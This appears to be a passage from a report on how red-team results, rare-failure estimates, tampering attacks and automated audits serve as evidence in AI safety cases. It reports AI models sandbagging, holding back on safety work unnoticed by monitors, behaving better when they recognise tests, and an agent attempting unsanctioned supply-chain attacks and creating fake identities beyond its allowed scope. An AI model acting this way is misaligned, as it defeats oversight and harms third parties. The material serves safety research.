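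Every campaign in the table finds harm in an unsafe model 90% of the time, but the evidence from null results ranges from zero to almost 16 bits, depending on how often the same attack also succeeds against an acceptable model. A null result from one campaign with success rates of 0.9 against an unsafe model and 0.1 against an acceptable one provides more evidence than null results from five campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.85. It provides about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts at the rates in the table. A high attack success rate is not enough to make a search a good test, because an attack that breaks every model can't distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones.

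The formula depends on the ratio of the two miss rates, $1-q_1$ and $1-q_0$, although Kaur attributes a campaign's value to the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$. If those rates were 0.999 and 0.99, the gap would be only 0.009, but a failed campaign would still provide 3.3 bits of evidence. However, the campaign would fail against only 1% of acceptable models, so testers would rarely get that evidence.

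This is close to the position of the AI Security Institute, whose testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. If success means finding any jailbreak eventually, both rates are near 1. A tester can separate the rates by defining success more strictly, for example as finding a universal jailbreak within ten hours.

For fixed prompts, the formula shows which harms a benchmark is large enough to test. Suppose an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is 1%, a clean run of 458 prompts divides the odds that the model is unsafe by ten. If it is 0.01%, the same reduction takes 46,049 prompts. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds once the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates for the most catastrophic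 misuse.

Kaur also calculates that, at a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence that the model is acceptable as a run with one harmful reply. A run with only one harmful reply is still evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would give about five and an acceptable one two or three.

### Campaigns and positive controls

The weight grows in proportion to $n$, so it matters what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. The prompts share the same ideas and mistakes, and if the expert's approach can't work on this model, the hundredth prompt is no more likely to succeed than the first. A second independent trial has to start again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the framework in their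 own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

Separate campaigns can still miss the same unsafe models. Suppose an attack method works every time on 90% of unsafe models and never works on the other 10%. For a single campaign, $q_1$ is 0.9. But all five campaigns will fail on any model in that 10%, so the chance of five failures on an unsafe model is 10%, instead of the one in 100,000 it would be if the campaigns were independent. If $q_0$ is 0.1 and independent between campaigns, the five failures provide 2.6 bits of evidence instead of 15.85. Five runs of the same tool would then provide slightly less evidence than one, so a tester would do better to try a different method.

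To weigh a null result, a tester also has to know $q_1$. Estimating it requires a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the flaw. The tester runs the same procedure on the control and counts how often the procedure finds the flaw. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Without this rate, nobody can tell whether a null result came from a strong attacker or from one that never finds anything.

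A few runs on a control don't measure $q_1$ precisely. If ten campaigns out of ten succeed, the 95% lower bound on $q_1$ is $0.05^{1/10}$, or 74%. Using that bound and a $q_0$ of 0.1, we can count on only about 1.8 bits of evidence from a null result in one campaign on the real target. The control also has to resemble the target. A model with its refusal training removed will fail under almost any attack, so its failure shows little about whether the attack would find a narrow weakness in a well-defended model. And if the target behaves differently when it detects a test, the success rate on the control will be too high an estimate for the target.

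$q_0$ is harder to measure because testers would need a model they already know to be acceptable. They can still use an upper limit on $q_0$, which gives a lower limit on the weight of the null result.

In 2026, Timm and colleagues' pool of fixed attacks contained no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the AI Security Institute's testers had already found some. OpenAI had worked to fix those, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The failed search is therefore probably better evidence of the attack pool's limits than of the model's safety.

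### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test that records only success or failure discards information. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful reply, which is more worrying than a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

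Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall along a straight line at the top of the range. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line is a power law:

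$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}.$$

For example, suppose that the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the one-in-100,000 prompt will have a probability of about 1.7%. A test that drew one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harm.

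Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence in most tests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

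In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew up to 500 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers or changes in how people use a model. Their method can therefore forecast what a particular attack generator would achieve with a hundred times as many prompts, but not what a different attacker would achieve. Best-of-N curves provide a similar forecast for repeated attempts at the same requests.

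### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Forecasting extends a trend from failures that are rare but measurable. Researchers have also tried to estimate a very small probability directly. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that produces the failure more often than the real distribution $p$, then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x]\right].$$

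Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from $q$ cause a failure, and each of the 100 was 100,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. The estimated failure rate under $p$ is then $0.1\times 10^{-5}$, or one in a million, from only 1,000 inputs.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with one that doesn't need to find any failures. Wu and Hilton fed tiny language models of one, two and four layers random tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish text or Python code. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular target. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion inputs for each source and chose targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce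 most of these events even once.

One of the two importance-sampling methods adapts the gradient attack GCG, so it is a red-teaming search with a correction for how unlikely its inputs are. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the region that produces the target. The better version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. This version is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

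Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes falsely reassuring estimates more heavily. Both importance-sampling methods had lower average losses than activation extrapolation, which did better than a constant guess. But many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. A tester working on a real model wouldn't have those probabilities.

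Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison on the same models with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest targets, and so returned zero. Activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest targets. Their own method uses the model's internal activations to break one rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of six successive thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million. This method did best or tied for best when errors in both directions counted about equally, but activation extrapolation beat it when underestimates counted much more. For a safety test, a method whose estimates are reliably too high may be the better choice.

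Zero estimates are a serious weakness because they occur when the search fails, when a tester most needs other evidence. Wu and Hilton give the example of the cryptographic function SHA-256. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton hope that similar reasoning about a model's internals could reveal risks that no search would find.

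Two 2026 methods estimate how often a larger model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity, draw replies from the copy, and reweight them. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 replies.

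*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. The method generates many replies in parallel, and at intervals it copies the partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. Each reply carries a weight that keeps the estimate unbiased. On three categories of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, the average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These harms weren't very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. In a test on a much smaller model, where the true probability was about $10^{-5}$, the average over 40 runs was within a few per cent of the truth. However, the spread between runs was larger than the estimate, so the result of a single run could be wrong by a factor of several.

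### Random use and deliberate attack

All of these methods estimate how often failures occur when inputs or replies are drawn at random. This is the right quantity for accidents in ordinary use, but a tiny failure probability may offer no protection against a deliberate attacker.

If randomness in a model's replies affects whether it complies with a harmful request, an attacker can ask again. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them in 10,000 tries.

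An attacker can also change the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the paraphrase most likely to elicit one. For another request, the estimate rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.15%. Checking a probability as small as $10^{-12}$ by ordinary sampling would take too many tries, but the researchers confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful replies within far fewer.

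If the rarity comes from the inputs, an attacker can skip the random draw and send the failing input directly. Suppose that input $x^\star$ always causes a failure and the test distribution $D$ produces it with probability $D(x^\star)$. Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{failure}] \ge D(x^\star).$$

An estimate of the failure rate can therefore rule out $x^\star$ only if it is reliably below $D(x^\star)$. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive, which would in principle cover attackers too. But if $D$ draws a 20-token suffix at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, each suffix has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and the smallest probabilities Wu and Hilton tested were around $10^{-9}$. An estimate with that precision would miss a single working suffix. A search such as GCG might still find it because it follows the gradient instead of drawing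 suffixes at random.

Jones and colleagues point out that optimization has the opposite weakness. It can find failures so unlikely that no ordinary user would encounter them, and it can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck. A developer worried about both accidents and attacks needs both kinds of test.

### Whether proofs can supply the upper bound

Search can't establish an upper bound on the worst case, but a proof might. Engineers use formal verification to prove safety claims about some control systems. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that existing techniques don't readily apply to language models, because these models have too many possible inputs and outputs and their replies are random.

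Their own method gives a provable lower bound on the probability of harm for one fixed prompt. It treats the model's possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this sum, so the method can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The only upper bound in their experiments is a statistical one from ordinary sampling. For one prompt to a 3-billion-parameter model, the provable lower bound was about $4\times10^{-7}$ and the statistical upper bound was 5%. By the rule of three, lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take three million harmless replies to that prompt alone.

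Other certificates cover many inputs but stay close to a known prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that runs the model on many randomly masked copies of a prompt and takes a vote. If an attacker changes $r$ of a prompt's $N$ tokens and each copy keeps $k$ tokens at random, the share of copies that contain none of the changes is

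$$\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Copies without any of the attacker's changes are the same as they would have been without the attack, so a large enough majority among them guarantees the result. The defence estimates the vote by sampling copies and gives no answer when the margin is too small. With 100 tokens and ten kept in each copy, 58% of copies are untouched if the attacker changes five tokens, but only 10% if the attacker changes 20. Most jailbreakers write the entire prompt themselves, so a guarantee about small edits to someone else's prompt doesn't limit them.

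Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once some number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because real attacks lose effectiveness gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker guarantee in which the attack fails with high probability rather than always, and estimates that probability from the behaviour of two known attacks, GCG and PAIR. Neither guarantee would cover a jailbreak designed to survive altered characters.

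Certificates that cover randomly chosen jailbreaks give wide bounds. *Lumos* (2025) gives bounds for ten prompts, each tested with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. On average, the certified share of safe behaviour was between 39% and 90% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and between 52% and 76% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even a narrow interval would describe the average jailbreak in that collection, not the most effective one.

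The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, is trying to estimate rare failures from a network's weights without running it on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. They estimated probabilities around two in a million to within 30%, using about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights, and the researchers expect that trained networks will need a different approach. The method also estimates an average over random inputs, so it wouldn't bound what a chosen input could do.

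Researchers can currently prove results about single prompts on models of up to 14 billion parameters, about small edits to a prompt, or about an attack that behaves as assumed. None of these results gives a useful upper bound on what an attacker who can choose any input could get from a leading model. Developers can sometimes get such a bound by restricting the system around the model, as CaMeL does for tasks that an agent can plan before it reads any untrusted text.

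## Searching for hidden abilities and misaligned conduct

Testers can optimize a model's weights as well as its prompts, and they can look for problems other than misuse. They may want to know what a model could do, including abilities it doesn't show by default. Bringing out these abilities is called elicitation. They may also want to know what the model would do unprompted, such as whether an agent given an ordinary task would break into somebody else's system. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so its testers also need to know what it would do after someone altered its weights. The findings can differ for the same model. For example, a model might be able to write malware but never do so unprompted, and refuse when a user asks, yet comply after brief retraining.

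The earlier definition of the worst case extends to altered models. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes a tester may make to the weights or to the model's internal activity, and let $h_\delta(x)$ be the harm score after change $\delta$. Then

$$W_\Delta = \sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\sup_{x\in X} h_\delta(x) \ge W,$$

because $\Delta$ includes making no change. This suggests a way to get what prompt search can't supply, an estimate that errs on the high side. But nobody can compute $W_\Delta$ either. The worst result from the alterations a tester has tried could still be below $W$.

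### Altering a model to anticipate prompt attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well this works. They applied eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, to make Llama 3 8B forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published model, for 65 in total.

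They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks disturbed the model's internal activity, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small amount of text. They measured success by how much the model's accuracy rose on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

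On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI also supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Milder alterations, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text, were less powerful, but they tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to prompt attacks. The researchers also used four other attacks to predict the result of the worst prompt attack on each model, and the correlation was 0.83 when the four included tampering, compared with 0.77 when they did not.

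Fine-tuning therefore gave a conservative estimate in most of these cases, but it could fail in several ways. On the original Llama model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because nearly all are snapshots of eight training runs on one small model. Che and colleagues add that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms. A developer could also train a model to resist fine-tuning without making it resist prompts. One of the eight methods, TAR, aims to resist tampering, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points, but its models wrote so poorly that this resistance was of little use.

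The estimate can also be too conservative to distinguish good defences from bad ones. Against the best version of each of the other seven methods, prompt attacks reached 27% to 39% accuracy, and tampering reached 57% to 71%. Representation rerouting held up better than a method called RMU with latent adversarial training under prompt attacks (28% versus 39%), but slightly worse under tampering (66% versus 64%). For a closed model that outsiders can't retrain, the tampering result would be misleading about which defence to choose.

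Tampering with an open-weight model directly tests what an attacker could do. For every method that had left the model usable, tampering recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of test before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and millions of dollars for computation, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

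The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while it answered questions. The training material included laboratory protocols with errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

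Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology benchmarks | One point above o3 on one, below it on the others |
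| External biology tests by SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slight gain, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either domain.

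Calling this a worst-case estimate assumes that outsiders couldn't do much better than OpenAI's own training methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders might, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker could continue pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, the comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the team didn't maliciously fine-tune those models. The team also acknowledges that if each release is compared only with existing models, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which looked important at the time.

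Later models have made o3 a much less useful reference point. In July 2026 OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It later concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the cybersecurity threshold for Critical, the level above High. According to OpenAI, Astra had combined vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. *TamperBench* (2026), which presents a standard set of tampering attacks, puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, developers of new open models can't expect the reassuring result that OpenAI got for gpt-oss. Even that result may not last, because the gpt-oss weights remain available to attackers, who now have better models to help them write training data and tools.

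### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might hide an ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other to find out whether testers would notice. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three performed at full ability but had distracting habits or other oddities. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

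In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, and even named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Its suspects included an ordinary small model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two correctly.

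Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in both sandbagging models. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hidden skill, but the researchers confirmed afterwards that it worked. Teaching the models not to refuse did not improve their performance, since they had been answering badly without refusing. Training on one task could restore performance on others in Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but this didn't work against selective sandbagging like Oak's.

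Reinforcement learning can stall when used to draw out hidden abilities, because a model that avoids every good answer leaves nothing to reinforce. It stalls for the same reason when training an attacker whose early attempts all fail. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models' scores stayed low through further reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on worked examples quickly restored them. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could also detect the underperformance.

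OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss, so this failure could in principle have affected its estimate, but there is no sign that it did. The model's biology scores rose during training, and Wallace and colleagues' fine-tuning on worked examples for hacking added no more than four percentage points. A future model that recognized the purpose of the training might be harder to test. Jang and colleagues found that current leading models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training.

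Worked examples also have to come from someone who can do the task. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examines what happens when the supervisor is less able than the model. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning was reliable, but neither was reliable alone. According to the summary published by MATS, the research programme, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit errors in the scoring, while fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker. Even the combination could fail if the model could distinguish training from deployment, because the model could work well during training and underperform afterwards.

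All these experiments used models that researchers had trained to sandbag. The Decoder notes that this trained behaviour may be more superficial, and so easier to remove, than deception a model learned on its own. Detectors also face the same problem as jailbreak defences. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) warns that a detector that does well against one way of sandbagging can miss another.

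### When a model recognizes a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test makes any null result weaker. Suppose an unsafe model recognizes a share $r$ of test campaigns and behaves well in all of those. A campaign that would otherwise find harm with probability $q_1$ now finds it with probability

$$q_1' = (1-r)\,q_1.$$

In the earlier example, campaigns had success rates of 0.9 against an unsafe model and 0.1 against an acceptable one. If the unsafe model recognizes 80% of campaigns, the evidence from one null result falls from 3.17 bits to 0.13. If it recognizes 90%, a null result is slightly more likely from the unsafe model than from the acceptable one. Running more campaigns helps only if they are harder to recognize.

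OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a related warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable. It says readers should consider the results alongside OpenAI's findings on whether the model recognizes evaluations.

The attacker in an automated test can underperform too. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. If a developer used such a model to search for failures, it might find none only because it had held back. A positive control would reveal this if the attacker couldn't tell the control from the real target.

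### One model auditing another

In automated auditing, one model, the auditor, searches for misconduct by another, the target. The auditor builds a scenario and writes everything in it except the target's responses, including the user's messages, the output of software tools and other people's replies. It can also return to an earlier point and try something different. A judge model then scores the target's conduct. The process resembles a jailbreak search, but the auditor has to give the target an opportunity to misbehave without asking it to.

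AISI used this method after an incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. The technical report, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, records 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, an agent running the model Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target depends on. To AISI's knowledge, the attempts failed and did no harm.

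Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, recreated this kind of situation at AISI with an auditing tool called Petri. A model wrote 100 scenarios in which the target had to solve a difficult hacking challenge. The instructions listed the networks the target could attack, which excluded the public internet, although internet access appeared to be available. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the researchers could simulate the end of a long session without running all of it. They ran each scenario five times for up to 200 turns, mainly with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. They turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the target would attempt without them.

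Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. It also created fake identities and submitted harmless contributions to win a maintainer's trust. Some runs ended while Astra was still struggling to open an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests. Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of these runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the most severe attacks dropped from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

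The simulation may have affected these results. Recognizing a test usually makes a model look safer, but Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying its targets weren't real. It did this more often than the earlier models, which may explain part of the increase, though Souly and colleagues can't tell how much. They point out that Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that some of the flaws it cited as signs of a fake didn't exist. For example, it called a string of 64 characters fake because it had counted 63. Its stated reasons may have been excuses rather than causes. They also argue that attacking out-of-scope targets breaks the instructions whether or not the targets are real. That is true, but it doesn't show that Astra would attack equally often in a real setting. The July incident is better evidence that simulation isn't the whole explanation, though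 the most serious case involved a different model.

OpenAI reports that its alignment evaluations found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be right, because AISI tested a narrow type of misconduct in scenarios designed to bring it out, so the 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would misbehave in this way in ordinary use. For such an estimate, OpenAI uses deployment simulation, which replaces the final reply in past conversations with one from the new model. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used this method to forecast 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. When it applied the method to GPT-5.5, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. But a random sample of past conversations would contain few situations like AISI's.

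### Elicitation or creation

A critic could object that strong optimization creates the behaviour it is meant to find. Enough training on malware will teach almost any model to write malware, and an auditor that blocks every legitimate way to finish a task may push a model to break the rules. The result would then reflect the optimization more than the model.

The importance of whether an ability was hidden in the model or created by fine-tuning depends on the threat. The difference doesn't matter if an attacker can download the model and afford the training. The release decision then depends on whether this model is a better starting point than others, and finding out would require giving the others the same training. If an attacker can only send prompts to a closed model, they can't use an ability that only fine-tuning could create. The distinction is essential if the concern is that a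 model is deceiving its testers.

The amount of optimization is a useful clue. Jang and colleagues suggest treating an ability as latent if a prompt with a similar meaning brings it out, or if some nearby setting of the weights does. With $\theta$ as the original weights, $\theta'$ as the altered ones, and $\mathcal{T}^*(x)$ as the set of successful responses to task $x$, the second test is

$$\|\theta-\theta'\|<\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{\theta'}\left[\text{response}\in\mathcal{T}^*(x)\right]\gg 0.$$

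They offer this as a heuristic and don't fix a value for $\delta$. Some cases are clear even without a set value. In Che and colleagues' tests, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods, and a model could hardly have learned that much biology in one step.

A small amount of training can still create an ability if a training example contains the solution. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on one example raised most models' scores at noughts and crosses to nearly 100%, including those of models with no hidden ability. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the game in the example. Testers should check whether the training material contains the answers, and measure the gain on tasks that can't be solved by copying.

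Models without the flaw provide another check. If the same training is given to a suspect model and a clean one of similar ability, the hidden part can be estimated as

$$\text{hidden ability} \approx \text{gain}_{\text{suspect}}-\text{gain}_{\text{clean}}.$$

Oak's results show why the subtraction is needed. Training raised its score on hacking challenges by about 36 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13. If the password released everything Oak was hiding, the other 23 points were ordinary improvement. Giving the same training to the original Llama model that the red team turned into Oak would help show whether they were. Testers of a new model rarely have such a close match, and unrelated clean models are a rough substitute because their gains vary. One honest model in the experiment gained ten points on a science test, enough to keep the blue team suspicious of it.

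For misconduct, the equivalent control is to put other models in the same scenarios. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely or never completed the attacks that Astra did, so AISI's scenarios didn't make those attacks inevitable. But a less capable model may have been just as willing and failed to think of the attack or carry it out, so testers also need to compare how often each model started one. Choosing scenarios because the target misbehaves in them can also inflate the difference between models, but it can't explain most of AISI's result. Even if the 29% included the ten scenarios chosen for Astra's misconduct, where the rate was 52%, the other ninety would have averaged about 26%.

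Changing one feature of a scenario at a time can show what the behaviour depends on. The added sentence about scope eliminated most of Astra's severe attacks in those ten scenarios, so unclear limits were probably a major cause. The four remaining attacks are harder to attribute to the scenario, though they are too few to give a precise rate.

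## Attack results as evidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace and car industries later adopted it, and interest among AI developers has grown since 2024.

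### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "a novice can't get useful help with a biological weapon from this model". Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as the log of a red-team exercise. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Broad claims are hard to test, so the developer splits them into narrower ones until evidence can support each one.

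*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example from ordinary software that applies almost unchanged to attack tests. To claim that a test process is sound, a developer has to show that it judges outcomes correctly, that the procedure is sound, and that the tested software is the software in use. In an attack test, these claims concern the judge, the search and the model version, respectively. Bloomfield and Rushby add a side claim that nothing else could make the test misleading, without which the other claims could all be true and the conclusion still false.

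Developers sometimes don't explain why their evidence supports their safety claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a case that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that it concludes from its evidence that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without explaining why the evidence is enough. A developer who concludes that the risk is acceptable just because they found no jailbreak omits the same explanation.

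Which attack results matter depends on what the developer is arguing. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards, so the relevant searches try to draw out hidden abilities, as OpenAI did with its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. In a safeguards case, the developer accepts that the model has the ability but argues that refusals, classifiers and bans keep attackers from using it, so the relevant searches look for jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses inability arguments where possible, and safeguards arguments once a model has dangerous abilities.

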